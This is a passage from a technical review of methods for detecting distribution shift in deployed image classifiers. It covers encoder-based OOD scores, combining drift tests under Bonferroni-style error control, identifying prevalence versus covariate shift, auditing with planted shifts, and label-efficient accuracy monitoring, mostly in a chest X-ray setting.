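|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels, maximum softmax | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| Encoder that matches altered copies, nearest neighbour | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
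| Encoder that matches altered copies, Mahalanobis | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| Encoder that predicts rotation, nearest neighbour | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 |
| Generative model that fills in hidden parts of the image | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| CLIPN, trained on images and captions | 0.442 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

The encoders trained without labels did little or no better than guessing on faces and cars. An encoder can match two altered copies of a face using the person's identity, without representing their expression.

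The performance of CLIPN, a version of CLIP adapted to reject unfamiliar images, depends heavily on its training data. The captions in that data often named a car's make and model, and CLIPN beat the classifier on cars. The captions were less useful for emotions. For example, the word "angry" accompanied a picture of a fist.

The embeddings may still have contained information about the label that a better score could have used. The encoders were also trained from scratch on images only 64 pixels wide, and the encoder for cars was trained on only about 6,000 images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the classes look less alike, the encoder that matches altered copies did reasonably well. Labels did not solve the problem either. On faces, the labelled classifier still accepted 88% of the unfamiliar expressions at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

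Yang and colleagues suggest using unlabelled methods where this blindness is acceptable. A hospital that only wants to separate healthy patients from sick ones may not need to distinguish a new disease from a known one it resembles. A detector meant to flag new diseases does need to make that distinction, and no training set can contain diseases that do not exist yet.

### Novel features and confusing pairs

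Much larger encoders, pre-trained on a wider variety of images, can also lack a feature. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) applies the familiarity hypothesis to these encoders. Most anomaly detectors measure the distance between a new image's embedding and those of normal images, so they miss an anomaly if the encoder does not represent what makes the image anomalous.

Their remedy compares the encoder's computation with its input. They use a B-cos network, whose computation for any particular image reduces to a single linear map. The weights of this map, $w(x)$, resemble the parts of the image that the network used. The novelty score is

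$$1 - \cos\big(w(x),\, x\big),$$

which is high when much of the image is not reflected in the weights. They add this score to the usual distance between embeddings.

The combined method missed up to 40% fewer anomalies than the best previous method on difficult benchmarks, but its overall advantage was smaller. Across eight datasets, the AUROCs that Sivaprasad and Fritz report average 0.946, compared with 0.939 for the previous method. The gain was largest for defects in manufactured objects (0.893 compared with 0.864), where the method computes the novelty score directly from pixels. A specialised method that compares small image patches reached 0.991 on these defects, so a detector designed for local detail can do much better than either. For new kinds of object, Sivaprasad and Fritz compute the score from an inner layer, so it can't detect anything that the earlier layers have lost.

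Some widely used encoders also give similar representations to pictures that people can easily tell apart. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) trained an image generator to reconstruct scenes from an encoder's embeddings. Giving the encoder a sharper image improved the reconstructions with DINOv2 but hardly improved them with CLIP, which suggests that CLIP's embeddings contain much the same information for a blurred photograph as for a sharp one. A monitor built on CLIP might be slow to detect a lens going out of focus.

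### Monitoring street scenes

The most favourable evidence for independent encoders comes from driving. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, compared four families of pre-trained encoder: CLIP, DINO, its successor DINOv2, and Grounding DINO, which learned to find objects described in words. They fitted density models to the embeddings of images from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and used a low density as the sign of an unfamiliar scene. (Densities of embeddings also depend on the choice of coordinates, but the practical results were often good.)

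The comparison methods are established OOD scores computed on a segmentation network, which labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The table gives FPR@95, with familiar scenes counted as positives.

| Network and score | Road hazards | Inserted objects | Dense fog | Drops on the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation network, entropy of the output | 88% | 86% | 90% | 86% |
| Segmentation network, nearest neighbour | 78% | 91% | 88% | 94% |
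| Segmentation network, gradient size | 43% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| ImageNet classifier (Swin), density | 44% | 53% | 35% | 5% |
| CLIP (ResNet-50), density | 52% | 57% | 53% | 16% |
| Grounding DINO (Swin), density | 16% | 2% | 0% | 2% |

Grounding DINO was excellent on all four shifts. The ImageNet classifier had the same type of architecture and density model, so most of the difference probably comes from training. Grounding DINO learned to locate objects, which helps when the anomaly is an object on the road.

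The comparison is weaker evidence against the monitored network than it appears, because it changes both the network and the score. One score based on the segmentation network's own gradients nearly matched Grounding DINO on fog and drops, although it was useless for inserted objects. The encoders' figures are also somewhat optimistic, since Keser and colleagues highlight the versions that did best on the test data.

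Detectors built on these encoders missed many foggy and rainy scenes. Even the best detector accepted 36% of scenes with light artificial fog. Grounding DINO found nearly every image with artificial raindrops on the lens, but missed about a third of real rainy scenes in which the lens stayed clear. The larger versions of DINOv2 missed between 54% and 84% of the images in dense fog. The original DINOv2 had been almost perfect at rejecting images from other domains, such as street numbers among satellite photographs, but foggy street scenes show the same kind of subject as clear ones.

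### Do different encoders share the same gaps?

Adding another encoder would not help if every encoder ignored the same features. *Same Space or Not* (2026) tests encoders on 1,000 questions, each showing four views of a scene. One view contradicts the others, for example because two objects have changed places. The encoder's answer is the view whose embedding is least similar to the other three. Nine versions of CLIP and four vision transformers all scored between 19% and 22%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. On questions where two objects had changed places, they scored between 5% and 10%.

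Scores this far below chance suggest that something else, probably the camera angle, affected the embeddings more than the contradiction did. Increasing network size made no consistent difference. Many encoders share this gap, at least when the detector compares embeddings by overall similarity. A classifier trained to find the contradiction in the embeddings might still succeed.

Other gaps differ between encoders. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) finds that rotating an image changes DINOv2's embedding much more than that of SigLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions. In the driving benchmark, one version of CLIP missed 22% of real rainy scenes and Grounding DINO missed 35%, but for lens flare CLIP missed 47% and Grounding DINO 5%. The metamer experiments found that networks also differ in which constructed images they confuse. A second encoder is therefore likely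 to detect some of the shifts that the first misses, but not those missed because both encoders were trained, or their embeddings compared, in the same way. None of these experiments varied the overlap in training data while holding everything else fixed, so they cannot show how much that overlap contributes to the gaps encoders share.

### Alarms about harmless changes

An independent encoder does not reflect which features the monitored model uses, so a detector built on it can raise an alarm over a new typeface for the date even if no diagnosis changes. Larger batches make this worse because the test then also detects shifts too small to be worth investigating.

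The driving benchmark gives indirect evidence on this point. At the usual threshold, Grounding DINO with the better density model flagged essentially every image from a set of Indian street scenes. The flags were correct, since all the training scenes came from elsewhere, but flagging every image does not help anyone decide which ones to distrust.

The size of the score was more informative than the alarm. Keser and colleagues used Grounding DINO to rank the Indian scenes by familiarity and measured how accurately three networks segmented them. One network's average overlap between predicted and true regions was 43.6% on all the scenes, 46.9% on the more familiar half and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. The other two showed the same trend. So the score carried some information about the segmentation networks' errors, even though it used nothing from those networks. But the gain of about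 six points required rejecting three quarters of the images.

Li and colleagues point out that developers often want a model to handle such changes instead of flagging them. A classifier that works equally well on images from a new hospital is more useful than one that raises an alarm whenever it receives them.

### The limit on every input-only detector

A detector that tests the raw input loses no information, but it still cannot detect pure concept drift, in which $p(y \mid x)$ changes and $p(x)$ does not. The total variation distance between the old and new input distributions is zero, so by the earlier bound the test's power is no higher than its false alarm rate. This is true whether the detector uses raw pixels, an independent encoder, the monitored model or all three together.

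*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, for example, fits a causal model to a survey of mental health among technology workers and uses it to generate artificial respondents. A classifier predicts whether each respondent has sought treatment. In 20 steps, the simulation halves the strength of the link between respondents' mental health interfering with their work and their seeking treatment. Respondents still report the interference, but it is less likely to lead them to seek treatment.

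The classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to 0.69, and its AUROC from 0.85 to 0.74. KS tests on the answers about work were never significant (the lowest p-value was 0.24). A detector based on principal components never raised an alarm.

Another monitor raised an alarm if the distribution of any of the 22 features moved by more than a fixed amount. This happened at 14 of the 21 points tested. The paper attributes these alarms to sampling noise, and their timing supports that. The first came when precision had hardly changed, and there were none at two later points where precision was below 0.68. KS tests on age also gave p-values below 0.05 at eight points, when chance alone would produce about one. The difference in age was similar in size throughout, so it probably reflects a small, permanent mismatch with the reference sample. It would have been a coincidence that a hospital acting on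 either signal was right to suspect a problem.

The monitors that raised no alarm were working correctly. The simulation changed only how the labels were generated, so neither the inputs nor the classifier's outputs could have revealed the drift.

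## How can detectors be combined and tested for what they miss?

Softmax tests and embedding tests miss different shifts, so a hospital can detect more by running both, if it controls the total false alarm rate. It can look for shifts that both miss by creating known shifts in held-out data and counting the alarms. Neither step helps with concept drift, but a few dozen correct labels will usually reveal a large fall in accuracy, whatever its cause.

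### Dividing up the false alarms

If a hospital runs two independent tests at the 5% level and acts when either one detects a shift, it will get false alarms on 9.75% of unshifted batches. Duo, the combined detector by Roschewitz and colleagues, prevents this increase by dividing the 5% equally among its tests. For a classifier with $K$ classes, it runs $K$ softmax tests and one embedding test at $5\%/(K+1)$ each.

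The stricter threshold reduces power. The table shows how often a test within a combined detector would detect a shift in one mean, if the same test used alone at the 5% level would detect that shift 80% of the time.

| Classifier | Number of tests | Threshold for each | Power of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| (One test alone) | 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 2 classes | 3 | 1.67% | 66% |
| 10 classes | 11 | 0.45% | 49% |
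| 100 classes | 101 | 0.05% | 25% |

The hospital can avoid some of this loss. With two classes, the two softmax tests always give the same p-value, so it can drop one and run the remaining two tests at 2.5% each, where each has 71% power. If a shift affects both representations and the tests are independent, at least one will detect it 92% of the time, which is better than a single test at 5%.

With more classes, the hospital can divide the 5% unequally. *Optimal Inference with Black-box Predictions* (2026) proves that α can be split between two tests in any shares $C\alpha$ and $(1-C)\alpha$ without raising the overall false alarm rate above $\alpha$. For the ten-class classifier, giving half of the 5% to the embedding test raises its power from 49% to 71%. The ten softmax tests then share the other half, and the power of each falls to 41%. The hospital must choose the shares before looking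 at the data.

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt replace the Bonferroni threshold with one measured on random splits of the reference data. On two-class datasets, this raised the threshold for softmax tests from 2.5% to 8.9% on average. The threshold can exceed the 5% target false alarm rate because KS tests are conservative when many values are tied, as a random forest's predicted probabilities often are. The estimate is rough, because with 100 splits the true false alarm rate could easily be 3% or 7%.

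They then paired softmax tests with tests on the raw columns of their 21 tabular datasets. With 1,000 rows, the pair was correct in 75% of cases, six percentage points more than tests on the raw columns alone. Part of the gain came from the pair's measured thresholds, which the single tests in this comparison did not use. A domain classifier trained on both the columns and the predictions was correct in only 63% of cases.

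Adding a detector does not always help. In an experiment on synthetic data, *DUAL* (2025) combined one kernel with each of several others. The best partner was not the strongest, because the strongest detected much the same differences as the first kernel. A partner with very little power of its own was worse than either. A second representation should therefore be good at detecting shifts and differ from the first, which favours an encoder trained on another objective over a second copy of the monitored model. (For single inputs, domain filtering applies two such networks in sequence.)

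Repeated testing also adds false alarms. A hospital that runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate on a separate batch every week should expect two or three false alarms a year. *Boot-AVT* (2026) describes a joint test that controls the false alarm rate across all monitoring times and a fixed set of kernels, which can use different representations. Its threshold accounts for the dependence between statistics computed from the same data. The guarantee is asymptotic, so the false alarm rate may be higher than intended in small samples.

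### A kernel that keeps the raw input

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, combine two representations within one MMD test. Their kernel is

$$k_\omega(x, y) = \big[(1 - \epsilon)\,\kappa(\phi_\omega(x), \phi_\omega(y)) + \epsilon\big]\, q(x, y),$$

where $\phi_\omega$ is a neural network with parameters $\omega$, $\kappa$ is a Gaussian kernel on its features, $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs, and $\epsilon$ is between 0 and 1.

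With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions of raw inputs are identical. Multiplying out the brackets shows why. The kernel is the sum of $(1-\epsilon)\kappa q$ and $\epsilon q$, and squared MMD is linear in the kernel, so

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2_{k} = (1 - \epsilon)\,\mathrm{MMD}^2_{\kappa q} + \epsilon\,\mathrm{MMD}^2_{q} \;\ge\; \epsilon\,\mathrm{MMD}^2_{q}.$$

A Gaussian kernel on raw inputs gives a positive MMD for any two different distributions. The right-hand side is therefore positive even if $\phi_\omega$ maps every image to the same point, so any difference is detectable in principle. But the signal has no guaranteed minimum size, and on large images the raw-input term can be too small to detect in any realistic batch.

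The method trains $\phi_\omega$ on part of the old and new images, choosing the parameters that maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation. This approximately maximises the test's power to detect the shift between them when batches are large. The method then runs a permutation test on the remaining images, because a kernel tuned on the test images would also fit their noise.

Liu and colleagues trained the kernel on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and its newer test set, CIFAR-10.1. The kernel detected the difference 74% of the time, compared with 45% for a domain classifier and 32% for a Gaussian kernel of optimised width. On four other datasets, removing the raw-input part lowered average power only slightly, from 76% to 73%. Training the kernel for classification accuracy instead of power lowered it more, to 60%.

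The experiments did not test the case where $\phi$ is the monitored model's frozen embedding. The raw-input part might matter more there, because such an embedding can lack the changed feature altogether. The method needs many new images and fresh training for each batch. It is not a safe default, since Koch and colleagues found a learned kernel less sensitive than a domain classifier on retinal photographs.

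### Naming the shift

The right response to an alarm depends on what has changed. If only the prevalence has changed, a simple formula can correct the classifier's probabilities. Let $w_i$ be the new share of class $i$ divided by the old share. The corrected probability is

$$\hat q(i \mid x) = \frac{w_i\, p(i \mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\, p(j \mid x)}.$$

When pneumonia rises from 10% to 30% of patients, the weights are 3 for pneumonia and 0.78 for no pneumonia. Applying these weights corrects the probability of pneumonia for a patient with the haze from an outdated 53% to 81%. If a new scanner had caused the alarm, the same correction could make the probabilities worse.

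The second stage of the method by Roschewitz and colleagues tries to tell these cases apart. It starts after Duo has raised an alarm:

1. Estimate the new class proportions without labels, by finding the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \left( \hat P_{\text{ref}}(i) - \frac{1}{m} \sum_{x} \frac{p(i \mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\, p(j \mid x)} \right)^2,$$

where $\hat P_{\text{ref}}(i)$ is the share of class $i$ in the reference set and the inner sum runs over the $m$ new images. Under label shift, the division reweights the new images to resemble the old ones, so with the right weights the average probability of each class returns to its old share.

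2. Remove images from the reference set until its class proportions match the estimate.
3. Repeat the embedding test with the adjusted reference set. If the difference is no longer significant, report a prevalence shift.
4. If it is still significant, repeat the softmax test. If the outputs differed before the adjustment but no longer do, report a mixed shift. Otherwise, report a covariate shift.

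Roschewitz and colleagues found that, given 500 images (or 250 exams for mammograms), the method correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of covariate shifts and 75% of mixed shifts. The result for prevalence shifts is close to the best one could expect, because the test in step 3 uses a 5% significance level and so will wrongly find a remaining difference about one time in twenty.

Step 1 is the weakest point because it assumes that images within each class look the same as before. If a new scanner causes more false positives, the estimated prevalence is too high, and the adjusted reference set then has the same share of flagged patients as the new batch. The method could therefore report a mixed shift even though prevalence never changed. If a scanner instead causes enough false negatives during an outbreak to keep the flagged share constant, the method could report a covariate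 shift and miss the outbreak.

Step 2 also makes step 3 less sensitive. A reference set of 2,000 X-rays with 4% prevalence contains 80 cases of pneumonia, so matching a prevalence of 20% leaves only 400 images. Step 3 may then miss a small change in the images, and the method would report a mixed shift as a prevalence shift.

The method cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, so Roschewitz and colleagues suggest using recorded information about patients and equipment to tell them apart. One reviewer of the conference paper objected that it had not shown that identifying the shift is useful, because the experiments did not test any corrections.

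The Alibi Detect software library's tutorial *Context-aware drift detection on news articles* shows how to avoid resampling by comparing new inputs with old ones that received similar predictions. A change in class proportions alone should then not raise an alarm. In the example, stories about baseball and hockey became more common and stories about computers became rarer. Over 50 trials, an ordinary MMD test consistently raised alarms, while the context-aware test roughly kept to its intended false alarm rate.

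### What monitoring tools do by default

Seldon's Alibi Detect library leaves the choice of representation to the user. By default, its MMD detector uses a 5% significance level and does no preprocessing, so it compares whatever data it receives, including raw pixels. In its documentation, Seldon recommends reducing the dimensions of high-dimensional data first. The library supplies two ready-made ways to do this, an untrained autoencoder and the monitored classifier's softmax output, though Seldon warns that the softmax option focuses on label shift.

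The library also offers a learned-kernel detector, which by default uses 75% of the data for training and runs 100 permutations, according to Seldon's *alibi_detect.cd.keops.learned_kernel module*. With 100 permutations, a p-value has a resolution of about 1%, which is too coarse for the 0.45% threshold of a combined detector with ten classes.

DataEval's *Monitor shifts in operational data* uses an independent encoder, a ResNet-18 trained to classify ImageNet photographs. It runs four detectors on the embeddings and suggests a majority vote to reduce false alarms. But majority voting works poorly when detectors find different shifts, because it discards an alarm that only one of them raises. All four detectors also use the same embeddings, so they all miss shifts in features the encoder doesn't capture. In one of the chest X-ray experiments, a similar supervised encoder did not reveal the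 change in patients' sex.

The tutorial's domain classifier raises an alarm only when its AUROC exceeds 0.55. If a shift changes the share of women by $\Delta$ and the embedding reveals sex perfectly, the best possible AUROC is $0.5 + \Delta/2$, so a change of less than 10 percentage points would stay below the threshold no matter how large the batch is. This threshold may be sensible if small changes are harmless, but users should know that choosing it means ignoring them.

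DataEval tests the detectors by adding random noise to the images, and all four raise an alarm. This test is easy because the noise significantly changed 508 of the 512 embedding coordinates and the domain classifier reached an AUROC of 0.9997, so a detector can pass it and still miss a change in the patient population.

### Auditing with planted shifts

A more demanding audit plants shifts in features that ought to matter to the model. The chest X-ray experiments by Roschewitz and colleagues provide a template, which a hospital could extend as follows:

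1. List the features that could affect the diagnosis or the model's accuracy, such as age, sex, scanner, other diseases and the severity of pneumonia.
2. For each feature, draw 200 batches from held-out data with a changed share, for example 25% women instead of 50%, and record how many raise an alarm.
3. Draw 200 batches with no change to measure the false alarm rate. If the true rate is 5%, the result will usually be between 2% and 8%.
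4. Change which features occur together while keeping the share of each fixed. For instance, put the portable scanner's mark on half of the images of both sick and healthy patients.
5. Train a probe, a simple classifier such as logistic regression, to predict each feature from the embedding, and measure its AUROC on other images.
6. Measure the model's accuracy on the shifted batches, to learn which missed shifts are harmful.

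The probe helps explain a low detection rate.

| Probe can read the feature | Test detects the shift | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Record the batch size it needs |
| Yes | No | Try another test or a larger batch |
| No | No | Try an earlier layer or another encoder |
| No | Yes | Check what else changed in the batch |

A probe's success or failure is not conclusive. A simple probe can fail on a feature that a more complex one could read. It can also succeed by using a related feature, for example by predicting a patient's age from diseases that are common in old age. Balancing the probe's data on the related features reduces this problem. Planted shifts need the same care, because removing women from a batch may also change its mix of ages and diseases.

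Rare groups, such as the Native American patients in Koch and colleagues' test set, are hard to audit because a few hundred images are not enough to fill 200 separate large batches.

An audit finds only the gaps that someone thinks to test. Before 2020, nobody could have added COVID-19 cases to a test batch of X-rays. Artificial blur or noise can imitate some effects of a future scanner, but the scanner may change images in ways nobody has simulated.

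### What a few labels add

Labels make it possible to measure accuracy directly. Suppose a classifier was 95% accurate when the hospital tested it, and the hospital now has radiologists label a random sample of new cases. For a one-sided test at the 5% level to detect a fall to 85% with 80% power, the sample needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05} + 0.842\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15}}{0.95 - 0.85}\right)^2 \approx 44$$

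cases. This uses a normal approximation. An exact version needs 52 cases and raises an alarm if the classifier gets at least six of them wrong. It has a false alarm rate of 4.5% and detects the fall 81% of the time. The cause does not matter, so the test works equally well for a new scanner, a failed shortcut or concept drift.

Detecting smaller falls requires many more labels. The same formula gives 150 cases for a fall to 90% and 383 for a fall to 92%. More labels are also needed when the disease is rare. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 85%, the hospital needs 44 patients with pneumonia, which means labelling about 440 random X-rays if prevalence is 10%.

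Detecting large failures, however, takes very few labels. When the portable scanner's mark stopped predicting pneumonia, for example, accuracy fell from 95% to 50%. If the hospital labelled five X-rays and raised an alarm at two or more errors, it would detect this drop 81% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 2.3%.

A hospital can estimate a classifier's performance more accurately from the same number of labels by choosing which cases to label. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) divides cases into groups, samples some cases more often than others and corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. It proves that, under mild conditions, combining stratification with importance sampling gives a lower mean squared error than either technique alone. Every case must still have some chance of selection. If radiologists labelled only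 the cases the classifier was unsure about, they would miss the confident errors that a failed shortcut causes.

Another approach combines a few true labels with many synthetic ones. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a second model to label the remaining inputs, then use the true labels to correct the resulting error estimate. Suppose the synthetic labels imply that the monitored model has an error rate of 8% on the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases, they imply 9%, but the true labels show 15%. The corrected estimate is $8 + (15 - 9) = 14\%$. This estimate is unbiased however poor the second model is, though a better one makes it more precise.

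The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original error by more than a set tolerance. The bounds account for checking at every step. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images and supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, a monitor that used only the true labels did so at about step 800, and one that used no labels never did. These results used a permitted false alarm rate of 25% over the whole run, far more than the usual 5%.

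The monitored model can also supply the synthetic labels, but this helped slightly less, with an alarm at about step 760 instead of 790. In this case, Zhang and colleagues used the squared error of the predicted probabilities. With the ordinary error rate, the model's own labels would add nothing, because its predictions always match them.
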